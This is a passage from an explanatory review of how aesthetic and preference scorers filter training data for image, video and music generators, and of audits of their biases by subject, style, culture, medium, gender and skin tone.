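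Tencent also found that thresholds worked badly for one kind of WeLM-Image training data. Each sample pairs a target image with two to four source images and an instruction, such as to put one person in another's clothes. Tencent corrupted some samples to test which checks would detect the damage. Thresholds on a group of measures, including facial similarity, caption match and aesthetic score, rejected many valid samples. A vision-language model used as a judge caught nearly all the failures and rejected few good samples. Tencent now treats the aesthetic score as advisory for this kind of data. The result doesn't show that aesthetic cut-offs fail for ordinary images, since Tencent tested several measures together and was looking for inconsistent samples rather than unattractive ones.

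### Scoring with text prompts alone

Researchers at Meta avoided human aesthetic ratings altogether when they assembled the text-to-image data for WaiT. *WaiT for the Signal* describes two versions of the pipeline, one with the public model SigLIP 2 and one with MetaCLIP, both similar to CLIP. The positive phrases include "a professional photograph with great composition", and the negative ones include "a low resolution amateur snapshot". If a is an image's average similarity to the positive phrases and b its average similarity to the negative ones, the score is

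p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

where k is a multiplier that controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. The researchers kept images with p above 0.05. Along with a size limit and a watermark filter, this left about 40 million images from three public collections.

A minimum score of 0.05 is low, since an image equally close to both sets of phrases scores 0.5. How strict the filter is depends on k, which its description doesn't give. With k = 1, the lowest possible score would be about 0.12, because cosine similarities differ by at most 2, so the filter would remove nothing. With k = 100, a common value in CLIP models, an image fails once b exceeds a by about 0.03.

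The score depends on the choice of phrases instead of the choice of raters. These phrases contrast professional photography, good lighting and good composition with amateur photography, blur and low resolution, so the score mixes aesthetic and technical quality. Both sets mention photographs, so a painting shouldn't lose much just for being a painting. But none of the phrases describes what makes a painting or a diagram good.

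### Video

For video, a developer can score several frames of each clip with an image scorer, then has to combine the scores. Suppose that 12 of 16 frames score 5.4 and the other four score 3.8. The clip averages 5.0, so it passes if the average must reach 5.0 but fails if every frame must. A brief blurred transition can therefore get a good clip discarded under the stricter rule, even when its average is high enough. Neither rule measures motion, since shuffling the frames would not change the result.

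*Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a text-to-video generator that Motif Technologies trained on fewer than 10 million clips, compared with hundreds of millions for the leading open models. The company used what it calls a learned preference model to control the quality of its own collection of 2.8 million clips. This model may not be the same kind of preference model as PickScore.

### Aesthetic rewards after filtering

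HiDream.ai, Tencent and the Qwen team (for Qwen-Image-2.0) use aesthetic scores again after the main training, as rewards in reinforcement learning. So if one of these models makes overly polished pictures, the filtering of its training data may not be the main cause.

### Comparison of the systems

| System | Date | Scorer | Stage | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | Unnamed | From 640 pixels | Aesthetic filter, then the best images in each category |
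| ERNIE-Image | April 2026 | ERNIE-Image-Aes | Pretraining | Sampling weights for categories and images |
| MONET | May 2026 | LAION's open scorer | Dataset construction | At least 5.0, for LAION and COYO images only |
| JoyAI-Image | May 2026 | Unnamed, later ArtiMuse | All stages | 3.0, then 4.6; later above 60 and 65 on ArtiMuse |
| HiDream-O1-Image | May 2026 | LAION's open scorer, apparently V1 | Dataset construction | Removes low scorers; cut-off unpublished |
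| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 2026 | Unnamed | From the mixed 512- and 1,024-pixel stage | Aesthetic filter, stricter in fine-tuning |
| WaiT | July 2026 | SigLIP 2 or MetaCLIP with text prompts | Dataset construction | Probability above 0.05 |
| WeLM-Image | November 2026 | Internal, trained on comparisons | Data selection and mixing | Continuous score; advisory for multi-image samples |
| Motif-Video 2B | 2026 | Learned preference model | Data selection | Quality control of 2.8 million clips |

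Outsiders can't test the scorers behind Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-2.0 and WeLM-Image, or the one behind JoyAI-Image's cut-offs of 3.0 and 4.6. They can test LAION's scorers, ArtiMuse, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, and Baidu says it has released ERNIE-Image-Aes. Measuring a filter's effect on a dataset also requires the exact filtering rule and the unfiltered images. Baidu's image pool is internal and its weighting formulas are unpublished, so the scorer alone isn't enough to reconstruct ERNIE-Image's training data. MONET and WaiT come closest to allowing a full audit, because both start from public collections and state their cut-offs.

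## Which subjects, styles and visual properties score highly?

Most of the evidence on what aesthetic scorers reward concerns the second version of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, because anyone can download and run it. Taylor and colleagues ran it on two art collections with detailed records of each work: 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, whose collection spans 5,000 years, and 81,444 images from WikiArt, a user-edited online encyclopedia of visual art. In both, they counted the images that scored at least 6.5, the cut-off for the strictest tier of the LAION-Aesthetics dataset. They found the same biases when they repeated the count with a cut-off of 6.

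### Subjects and styles in WikiArt

WikiArt covers mainly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. It sorts works by genre (what they show) and style (how they show it). The table lists some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring genres and styles. The percentages come from dividing the published counts.

| | Images | Median score | At 6.5 or above | Share at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
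| **Genre** | | | | |
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0% |
| **Style** | | | | |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Romanticism | 7,019 | 5.87 | 371 | 5.3% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 | 4.9% |
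| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of WikiArt but 73% of the images that score 6.5 or above, so a cut-off at 6.5 nearly doubles their share. No abstract painting reached 6, and even a cut-off of 5 would remove more than half of them.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor reproduces the "male gaze" of Western art history. Their main evidence is that captions of its top-scoring web images often mention women. But nude paintings score low, which fits the argument badly because critics of the male gaze have written about the nude more than any other genre.

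Edouard Cortès, a French painter of Paris streets, scored best of the artists listed. Of his 214 works in WikiArt, 208 scored 6.5 or higher, and their median was 7.09. Counts from Merchant and colleagues imply that fewer than one in 100,000 large web images scores that high. Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar scenes, had 168 of 170 at 6.5 or above. Pablo Picasso had 1 of 762, Salvador Dalí none of 479, and Andy Warhol none of 107.

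Paintings by Cortès and Blanchard make up under 0.5% of WikiArt but about 16% of its top-scoring images. They also raise the figure for cityscapes. If WikiArt classes all their works as cityscapes, only 3.9% of the other cityscapes reached 6.5, about the same as for landscapes. The predictor may therefore give unusually high scores to one kind of Paris street scene rather than to cityscapes in general.

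Taylor and colleagues also looked at 97 images drawn at random from different score ranges in the two art collections and the LAION-Aesthetics dataset. The 27 images that scored 6.5 or above showed landscapes or nature (11), cities (9) and people (7). Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects and seven were abstract. The sample is small, and some of the nine cityscapes may be by Cortès or Blanchard.

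### Separating a shortcut from ordinary taste

An accurate predictor could produce these figures. If most people like a picture of a Paris street more than an abstract painting, a model that predicts people's ratings should score the street higher. The predictor uses subject as a shortcut only if subject changes its scores for pictures that people like equally. Testing for this requires human judgements of the same pictures, which Taylor and colleagues didn't gather for either art collection.

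*Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied SongEval, a model that predicts how people would rate a song. Developers use models of this kind to filter training data for music generators. SongEval was trained on people's ratings of 2,399 AI-generated songs. Nearly half were pop, averaging 3.50, while the 67 jazz songs averaged 2.44. Some of the low jazz ratings may reflect how badly the AI systems played jazz.

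Zhang and colleagues define a shortcut in terms of a song's rating y, genre g and musical quality q. If genre matters only through quality, then

I(y; g | q) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the genre helps predict the rating once the quality is known. A positive value means a model can reduce its training error by using genre as a clue. Nobody can measure q directly, so Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of a shortcut in several other ways.

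Zhang and colleagues first ran SongEval on two collections of real recordings, each with equal numbers of songs from ten genres. In one collection, pop averaged about 3.5 and jazz less than 2.5. This resembles the WikiArt result and has the same weakness, since listeners might actually prefer those pop songs. They then compared SongEval's choices between pairs of songs with people's choices. They also retrained the model to reduce the bias.

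| Pop compared with | People chose pop | SongEval chose pop | Retrained model chose pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 65% | 77% | 81% |
| Classical | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| Jazz | 46% | 62% | 46% |
| Hip-hop | 83% | 82% | 80% |

People chose pop over classical about two-thirds of the time, so ordinary taste explains much of SongEval's preference for pop in that comparison. But SongEval chose pop 13 percentage points more often than people did, which is evidence of a shortcut. It showed no such excess preference for pop over hip-hop. The jazz result is less reliable because the reported figures are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report that SongEval agreed with people on 87.9% of pop–jazz pairs. If all the figures came from the same pairs, SongEval's and people's rates of choosing pop could differ by at most 12 points, but the reported gap is 15.

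Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to measure how pop-like each song was. The rank correlation between this measure and SongEval's scores was 0.88 in one collection and 0.81 in the other, where 1 would mean the same order. Their retraining method gave more weight to songs with large errors and penalised differences in error between genres. It cut the correlations to 0.68 and 0.62, and raised overall agreement with people's choices from 68.7% to 71.5%. However, the retrained model overrated pop against rock and classical even more than the original had.

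For WikiArt, ordinary taste may explain why landscapes score higher than abstract paintings and why Cortès scores higher than Picasso. Taylor and colleagues point out that Picasso, Warhol and Dalí were more influential, but the predictor learned how much people like pictures, and someone can consider Picasso the greater artist and still prefer a Cortès. Taste is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Cortès and other painters of cities, because people would have to like 97% of his works more than they like about 92% of everyone else's cityscapes. The predictor has more likely learned to reward something his paintings have in common, though only human ratings could confirm this.

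### Culture and medium in the museum

Only 177 of the Metropolitan Museum images, or about 1 in 1,400, scored 6.5 or higher. They were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, 2 drawings, 1 piece of stained glass and 1 tempera painting. Taylor and colleagues also broke the scores down by museum department. This table shows 11 of the 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | At 6 or above | Share at 6 or above | At 6.5 or above |
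|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 3.9% | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
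| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0.11% | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0.02% | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art more highly than art from anywhere else except Japan. They acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because the predictor gives higher scores to flat pictures of recognisable things.

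The department figures suggest that this part is large. European paintings reached a score of 6 about 660 times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts, although both departments hold Western art. Greek and Roman art, on which much of the Western tradition draws, has the lowest median score of any department. The image of a vase or statue is usually a plain photograph, which a viewer could find dull even while admiring the object itself.

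A difference in medium can produce a large gap between departments without any cultural bias. A department's pass rate is

R = Σ a(m) × r(m)

where a(m) is the share of its images in medium m and r(m) is the pass rate for that medium. Suppose that 20% of paintings and 0.03% of objects pass, wherever they come from. A department with 80% paintings then has a pass rate of 16%, and one with 5% paintings has a pass rate of 1%.

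European objects are a fairer comparison for the non-Western departments than European paintings are. The four departments for Egyptian art, Islamic art, Ancient West Asian art, and the art of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania hold 38,607 images. At the rate for European sculpture and decorative arts, about one of these images should have reached 6.5 and about 12 should have reached 6. None reached 6.5, and 19 reached 6. The absence of images at 6.5 is therefore weak evidence of cultural bias. The count at 6 isn't clear evidence against bias either, because 15 of the 19 come from Islamic Art, which includes manuscript paintings. The other three departments had four images at 6 or above when about eight would be expected, but with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

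But medium may not explain everything. Sixty images from the Asian Art department scored 6.5 or above, and so did 60 Japanese woodblock prints. If these are the same works, none of the department's Chinese, Korean or Indian paintings reached 6.5, even though many are flat pictures of landscapes or people. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige account for 55 of the museum's top-scoring images, so the high scores may reflect the appeal of their landscapes rather than Japanese art in general. Shape could matter too, since CLIP's central crop removes most of a tall hanging scroll.

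Taylor and colleagues explain the Japanese exception by Western artists' long-standing fascination with "eastern" art. They may be right, but the theory of a Western gaze could also have explained low scores for Japanese art, so the scores are not a test of it.

Comparing works within one medium would be more informative. Researchers could use the museum's records to compare painted portraits from Europe, India and China, or stone heads from Greece, Egypt and Mexico, choosing works with similar backgrounds and in similar condition. If the gaps disappeared, medium would be the main cause. If they remained, the predictor would be responding to something that varies with culture, such as perspective, shading or format. Ratings from people in several cultures would then show whose taste, if anyone's, the scores matched.

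A cut-off of 6 removes every image from the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, whether the cause is a bias against photographs of objects or a cultural bias. The remedy depends on the cause. A separate cut-off for photographs of objects would fix a bias against that medium, but it would leave any cultural bias in how paintings are scored.

### Does the predictor measure photorealism?

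Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". It gave high scores to realist paintings in WikiArt and low scores to abstract ones. Most of its training images were photographs.

But their own results fit this description poorly. The museum's photographs scored lower than its European paintings, and its photographs of ancient objects scored lowest of all. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushstrokes, had a slightly higher median than Realist ones. Hokusai's prints use outlines and flat areas of colour, yet they reached 6.5 more often than any other artist's work in the museum. Dalí painted many of his impossible scenes in almost photographic detail, but his median was only 5.17. A preference for attractive, recognisable views of places and people would explain these results better than a preference for photorealism.

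The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* found that LAION's scorer gave disproportionately high scores to an anime picture and two casual snapshots, and that it tends to overrate AI-generated images. Baidu's team attributes the anime result to training data from AI art communities. That description of the training data fits the scorer's first version better than its second, for which it is only partly true because about 60% of the training images were contest photographs.

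The team chose these examples to illustrate biases and was promoting its own scorer, so they don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest that other scorers have different biases. ArtiMuse and UniPercept gave their highest scores in the set to black-and-white photographs. ArtiMuse also gave high scores to ordinary snapshots, such as amateur pictures of groups dancing in public parks. JoyAI-Image's developers selected late-stage training images with ArtiMuse, so their data could lean towards black-and-white photographs, which LAION's scorer wouldn't cause.

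### Where the top-scoring web images come from

Taylor and colleagues used the web address of each image in the LAION-Aesthetics dataset to compare the sources of images at different scores. The 25 most common domains supply about 36% of the images scoring at least 4.5. Most of these domains belong to online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts, such as Shopify, Getty Images and WordPress. Among images scoring at least 6.5, the top 25 domains supply about 52%.

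Thirteen domains appear in both lists. Most of the other 12 in the stricter tier are smaller sites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, including DeviantArt, Redbubble, 500px and SmugMug. The 25th is robertharding.com, a small nature-photography agency.

This pattern could easily reflect ordinary taste. Photographers choose their best pictures for a portfolio, while a shop needs a picture of every product it sells. The comparison also can't separate picture quality from subject, since nature photographers upload many landscapes. A researcher could separate the two by asking people to rate landscapes from portfolio sites and from ordinary blogs.

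The shift towards portfolio sites matters even if the scores are fair, because a developer who fine-tunes a generator on the strictest tier relies disproportionately on images by independent artists and photographers. Taylor and colleagues note that these groups have also lost work to image generators, and that nobody asked for their consent.

### Text and isolated objects

Merchant and colleagues split 39.1 million large web images into ten score bands and inspected ten examples from each. The low bands contained unappealing images with too much text and little colour. The images they saw in the higher bands had a clear main subject, attractive colours and no stray text.

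A hundred images is a small sample, but the counts from their filters also suggest that text-heavy images score badly. A text-detection model estimated that text covered roughly 10% to 60% of the picture in about 8.3% of the images. Only 25% of this group passed both the aesthetic cut-off of 4.73 and a separate brightness limit, compared with 53% of the other images. Some of the difference may come from the brightness limit, which removed very bright images, because documents and adverts often have white backgrounds.

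Low scores for text can be a matter of taste too. Many web images with text are banners full of prices and telephone numbers, and few people would call them beautiful. The predictor would be using text as a shortcut if it also gave lower scores to posters that people find well designed. It had few examples from which to learn the difference, since logos made up only 6% of its training images and some had faulty ratings. A filter that removes posters along with the banners would hinder developers who want their generators to draw legible text.

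Merchant and colleagues found a better candidate for a shortcut when they sorted images scoring above 6 by brightness. The brightest groups contained product photographs on white backgrounds, including many of diamond rings. The researchers suggest that an attractive object can raise the score of an otherwise plain picture, so a close-up of a ring may score as well as a carefully composed portrait. The predictor's linear formula makes this plausible, because a feature that adds points for jewellery adds them in any setting. However, they found the rings among images that already scored above 6, which doesn't show how often photographs of rings score that high. They also relied on their own judgement of which pictures deserved a high score.

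### Brightness, blur and soft textures

In July 2025, the company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator meant to avoid the glossy look of many AI-generated pictures. Krea partly blamed that look on LAION's scorer, which it described as highly biased towards images of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. It gave no measurements to support this. Captions that mention women are over-represented in the 6.5 tier, but the evidence for the three visual properties is thinner.

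The diamond rings show that very bright images can score well, but so can dark ones. Merchant and colleagues saw many attractive dark pictures and decided to filter dark images less strictly than bright ones. Bright images are also common in the collection as a whole. About 28% of its 39.1 million images had a brightness above 204, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). To test Krea's claim, a researcher would need to compare these counts with the brightness of high-scoring images, which Merchant and colleagues did not publish separately.

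Krea's point about blur concerns blurred backgrounds, not pictures that are blurred all over. A blurred background usually comes from a wide lens opening, which keeps only a narrow range of distances in focus, so a face is sharp while the trees behind it are soft. Photographers use this effect on purpose, often with expensive lenses, so photos that have it probably got high ratings in the photography contests that supplied most of the predictor's training images. Blur across the whole picture more often results from missed focus or a shaking camera.

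The predictor can therefore reward blurred backgrounds and still penalise blurred pictures. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) blurred whole photographs of faces, and their LAION scores fell. Lee, Millon and colleagues warn in Krea's later *Krea 2 Technical Report* that aesthetic and quality filters may reject a blurry image even if the photographer intended the motion blur or softness. This is consistent with Krea's earlier remark, because a picture of a dancer streaking across the frame has no sharp subject in front of a soft background.

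A direct test of background blur would take photographs that are sharp throughout and blur only the background, as a phone's portrait mode does. If the scores rose by more than people's ratings did, background blur would be a shortcut. The test should include photographs of documents and street signs, where people would probably find the blur pointless but a linear scorer might still reward it.

Soft textures are less likely to raise the predictor's score directly. When CLIP shrinks an image from 1,024 pixels square to 224, a hair or skin pore three pixels wide becomes smaller than one pixel, so the predictor can barely distinguish natural skin from waxy skin. It might still give higher scores for studio lighting, make-up or other things that often accompany smooth skin in photographs. But it may just not give waxy skin lower scores, in which case raising the cut-off would do little to remove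 it.

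## Do the scorers favour some groups of people?

A cut-off can change which people appear in a training set, as well as which subjects and styles. Researchers have looked for this effect in three ways. Taylor and colleagues counted words in the captions of high-scoring web images. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched pictures of people who differ in race or gender. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in individual pictures. The methods measure different things, and a result for one scorer often doesn't hold for another.

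### Words in captions

Taylor and colleagues searched the captions of images scoring at least 6.5 for words that name groups of people, then calculated each word's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is positive if the word gained share relative to the 4.5 tier. "Woman" and "women", counted together, had the highest PMI and matched the most captions, 15,706 or about 2.5% of the tier. Mentions of men and of LGBTQ+ people lost share. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians gained share, while mentions of Jews and Muslims lost it. Terms for Asian and African people had higher PMI than terms for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

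Some of these groups barely appear in the tier. "Gay" or "gays" matched 102 captions, "lesbian" 20, "transgender" 9, "bisexual" 2 and "non-binary" none. Counts this small are unreliable. Nine matches could easily come from an expected count anywhere between about 4 and 17, so chance alone could make the estimated change in share wrong by a factor of two. PMI is undefined for "non-binary" because zero has no logarithm.

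The two terms with a PMI of −0.95 are "white" and "Latino", each with its variants. Taylor and colleagues don't say which base of logarithm they used, so each term's share of captions in the 6.5 tier could be 52% (base 2) or 39% (natural logarithms) of its share in the 4.5 tier. For "Latino", the 6.5 tier has 26 matching captions, where a neutral filter would have left about 50 or 67. Anyone with the dataset could work out the base by counting the captions that match "white" in the 4.5 tier. They make up about 1.5% of the 6.5 tier, so they should make up about 3% of the 4.5 tier if the base is 2, or about 4% if the logarithms are natural.

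The result for "white" is almost no evidence about white people, because the search also matches white dresses, white walls and white backgrounds. Other terms have the same problem to a lesser degree. A caption with the word "African" may describe an elephant or a sunset, "Hindu" often describes a temple, and "Christian" is also a first name. Landscapes and views of buildings tend to score well, so captions with these terms could make up a larger share of the selected data even if no people appear in the images.

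Captions also often omit that a person is white. Taylor and colleagues point out that English speakers often treat whiteness as the default, so someone who captions a photograph of a white chef will usually write "chef". The low PMI for "Caucasian" and "European" therefore describes the unusual pictures whose captions use those words, and the result for pictures of white people in general could be different.

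Even the result for women, which rests on thousands of captions, has more than one possible explanation. The predictor may score a picture higher because it shows a woman, or pictures captioned "woman" may more often be of a kind that scores well, such as professional portraits. Suppose that portraits pass a cut-off at twice the rate of other pictures, whoever is in them. If 60% of the pictures captioned "woman" are portraits, but only 20% of those captioned "man", the "woman" pictures will pass at 1.33 times the rate of the "man" pictures. The predictor would not favour women as such here, but selecting pictures by its scores would still raise the ratio of women to men in a generator's training data.

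The audit also omits the effect of the lower cut at 4.5, which could change the overall result. Because each cut multiplies a group's share, the logarithms add:

PMI (both cuts) = PMI (cut at 4.5) + PMI (cut from 4.5 to 6.5)

If a group lost 20% of its share at the lower cut-off and then gained 20% at the higher one, it would end with 96% of its original share, even though the audit would show a gain. The change at the lower cut-off, which the audit leaves out, is also more useful to many developers, because cut-offs near 4.5 or 5 are far more common in large-scale training than 6.5.

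### Who was in the pool to begin with

A rise in a group's share doesn't show how large that share is, which also depends on who appeared in the images before filtering. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, estimated this from faces instead of captions. They drew about a million web addresses at random from the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B and managed to download 464,161 images. Software found 79,902 faces of at least 48 × 48 pixels, and two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's gender, race and age.

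Both classifiers found more men than women. FairFace labelled 57% of the faces in the English part and 61% of those in the multilingual part as male, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% as male. Both labelled between 50% and 60% of the faces as White and found that people aged 20 to 39 were overrepresented. Women appeared much more often among the younger faces than among the older ones. The association between being female and being in one's twenties was 0.35, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible).

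Sampling error is only about half a percentage point, but the two classifiers disagree about the share of men by around ten points, so most of the uncertainty comes from the classifiers. On its own benchmark, FairFace labels race correctly for 93.7% of White faces and 75.4% of other faces, so errors could distort the racial breakdown as well. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also failed to download more than half of the images they tried, and the missing ones may differ from the rest.

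These figures are compatible with the caption results, because a filter can raise women's share of a collection in which men are the majority. Using FairFace's estimate for the English part, pictures of women would have to pass the filter at 1.33 times the rate of pictures of men to reach equal numbers. Using DeepFace's estimate, they would have to pass at about 2.3 times the rate. The 6.5 tier might therefore have a majority of men, a majority of women or neither. Neither study shows which is true, because Dominguez-Catena and colleagues didn't study the aesthetic tiers and Taylor and colleagues didn't look for faces.

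The age pattern suggests that filtering may make the set younger even if the predictor's scores don't depend on age. This could happen if the predictor passes more pictures of women and the women in the pool are mostly young. Running the two classifiers on each aesthetic tier would test this. It would also give a direct, if imperfect, estimate of how many of the people pictured are white, which the captions leave unmentioned.

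### Matched pictures of different people

Neither captions nor face counts can show whether a scorer responds to the person or to the rest of the picture. Counterfactual images get closer, because they change the person's race or gender and keep the scene as similar as possible. Abdel Magid and colleagues used three synthetic collections:

- CausalFace consists of faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose.
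- SocialCounterfactuals shows people of different races and genders in the same occupation.
- PAIRS covers a range of professions and surroundings.

The researchers tested three preference models, PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, and two models that measure how well an image matches a text, CLIP and VQAScore. VQAScore does this by asking a vision-language model whether the image shows what the text describes. All five need a prompt, so the researchers paired the images with phrases such as "a photo of a sincere person". The phrases included flattering and insulting traits, political and religious descriptions, and occupations.

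For each model, image collection and prompt, they fitted a regression:

s = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Here s is the score, rescaled so that each model's scores on a collection have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a simplified case with only two races, where White and male are coded as 0 and Black and female as 1, the predicted score is β₀ for a White man, β₀ + β₁ for a Black man, β₀ + β₂ for a White woman, and the sum of all four coefficients for a Black woman. If β₃ isn't zero, the gap between men and women depends on race. A β₂ of 0.3 would mean that White women score 0.3 standard deviations higher than White men on otherwise similar pictures.

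On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named a job. The models tended to give higher scores to faces of whichever gender makes up most of that job's American workforce. However, they still scored men higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, and didn't do the reverse for majority-male jobs. The effects were weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or a workplace makes the occupation clear whoever is in the picture.

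The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor can't show this bias because it never receives the prompt. It could still give higher scores to images of women, or of nurses, in general.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also ranked the pictures within each matched set and averaged the ranks by race. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, and scored White men above White women. The order held even for prompts such as "dishonest", so these two models weren't simply linking White faces with good qualities. PickScore's differences were smaller but in the same direction. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last.

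VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people above Black people when the prompt was positive and below them when it was negative. VQAScore measures how well the text describes the picture, so a high score for "a photo of a dishonest person" is unfavourable to the person pictured. An average over all prompts could hide this bias, because the differences on positive and negative prompts would partly cancel out.

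Ranks also don't show the size of a gap. A group that comes first in every matched set might lead by 0.01 standard deviations or by a whole one. If a cut-off keeps 1% of the lower-scoring group, it would keep about 1.03% of the higher-scoring group with a lead of 0.01, and about 9% with a lead of 1. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the score differences between races varied while the order stayed consistent, so we can't predict what a filter would do from their rankings alone.

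The pictures also aren't perfectly matched, as the researchers acknowledge, because earrings, facial hair and backgrounds sometimes change along with race or gender. An image generator may draw some groups less well than others, and a scorer that measured only picture quality would then produce a racial ranking. With so many combinations of model, collection and prompt, some differences will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The consistency of HPS and ImageReward across all three collections is therefore stronger evidence than any single coefficient.

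These rankings don't cover the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. The paper studies this predictor, but it gives regression results only for the other five models and doesn't mention the predictor when discussing the rankings. The predictor's race results come from a separate experiment, in which Abdel Magid and colleagues altered generated pictures to raise their scores. They found that raising the predictor's score turned non-White faces White about as often as a neutral baseline did, whereas raising HPS or ImageReward scores did so far more often.

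### Lightening and darkening the skin

Xu held more of the picture constant by comparing it with edited copies of itself instead of comparing two people. The audit covered the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, and gave the three preference models the neutral prompt "a photo".

The edits used CIELAB, a colour system in which one number, L*, describes lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Software located the skin by its colour, then shifted its L* by −15, −10, −5, 5, 10 or 15 and softened the edges of the edited area. Pose, clothing and background stayed the same. Xu applied the edits to two groups of pictures:

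- 210 photographs of real faces from FairFace, the dataset behind the classifier of the same name, which gave 1,470 images including the originals.
- 54 pictures from the image generator SDXL, covering three scenes and six skin tones with three random starting points for each combination, which gave 378 images.

For picture i and a lightness shift of d, the quantity of interest is the change from the original's score:

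Δᵢ(d) = sᵢ(d) − sᵢ(0)

Xu summarises these changes with two numbers. The fidelity index is positive when editing the skin, whether lighter or darker, lowers the score on average. The asymmetry is negative when darker versions score higher than lighter ones, and positive when they score lower.

A third measure, best-of-n drift, shows how much a small preference can matter when someone uses the scorer to choose between images. The test picks the highest-scoring of four candidates and compares its skin tone with that of a randomly chosen one. It measures tone as an angle used in dermatology, the individual typology angle:

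ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

where b* is the colour's position between blue and yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin, so a negative drift means that the scorer tends to select darker skin. In the table, an asterisk marks a result that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic | Asymmetry, real | Drift, synthetic | Drift, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
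| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On the synthetic pictures, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor seemed to strongly favour darker skin, since darkening the skin raised its scores and lightening it lowered them. Choosing the highest-scoring of four pictures shifted the skin tone by 26.1 degrees, about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. A study of only synthetic pictures would have reported a serious bias.

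The effect almost disappeared on real faces. Darkening and lightening both lowered the score by a similar amount, and the small remaining asymmetry favoured lighter skin. The drift of +0.2 degrees was well within random error (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +2.6). If the means of groups A and B in the earlier example differed by only 0.03 points, a cut-off of 6.5 would admit about 1.2 images from A for each image from B. This only illustrates how small the number is, because the asymmetry isn't itself a gap between groups.

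Xu attributes the synthetic result to how SDXL draws different skin tones, and to the lighting and composition that change with them. This can't be the whole explanation, because each edited copy has the same lighting and composition as its original, so differences between SDXL pictures cancel out of Δ. Something about the synthetic pictures must have made darkening the skin raise the score by itself. Perhaps SDXL's faces were too bright or too glossy. The synthetic pictures also repeat a few scenes, whereas the real faces come from 210 separate photographs. The experiment shows that the synthetic result doesn't carry over to these real faces, but doesn't explain why.

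Among the other scorers, the drift failed to carry over in different ways. HPSv2's drift reversed, from darker to lighter skin. PickScore's drift kept its direction but shrank by more than a third. ImageReward had no significant drift on either group.

Comparing raw scores between models is risky because scorers use different numerical scales, which is why Abdel Magid and colleagues rescaled their scores before comparing them. Xu calls HPSv2's response to skin edits practically negligible because its fidelity index on real faces is about 90 times smaller than that of the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Yet HPSv2 had the largest drift of the four scorers on real faces, so its response was big enough to change which picture won. Xu does acknowledge that selection can turn a tiny difference in score into a substantial shift.

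### Did the edits affect some groups more than others?

An average over all 210 faces could hide opposite effects in different groups. FairFace sorts people into seven racial groups, and Xu used 30 faces from each. For the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the gap in asymmetry between East Asian and Indian faces had a p-value of 0.014, which would normally count as significant. But seven groups give 21 possible pairs, so the largest difference will often look significant by chance.

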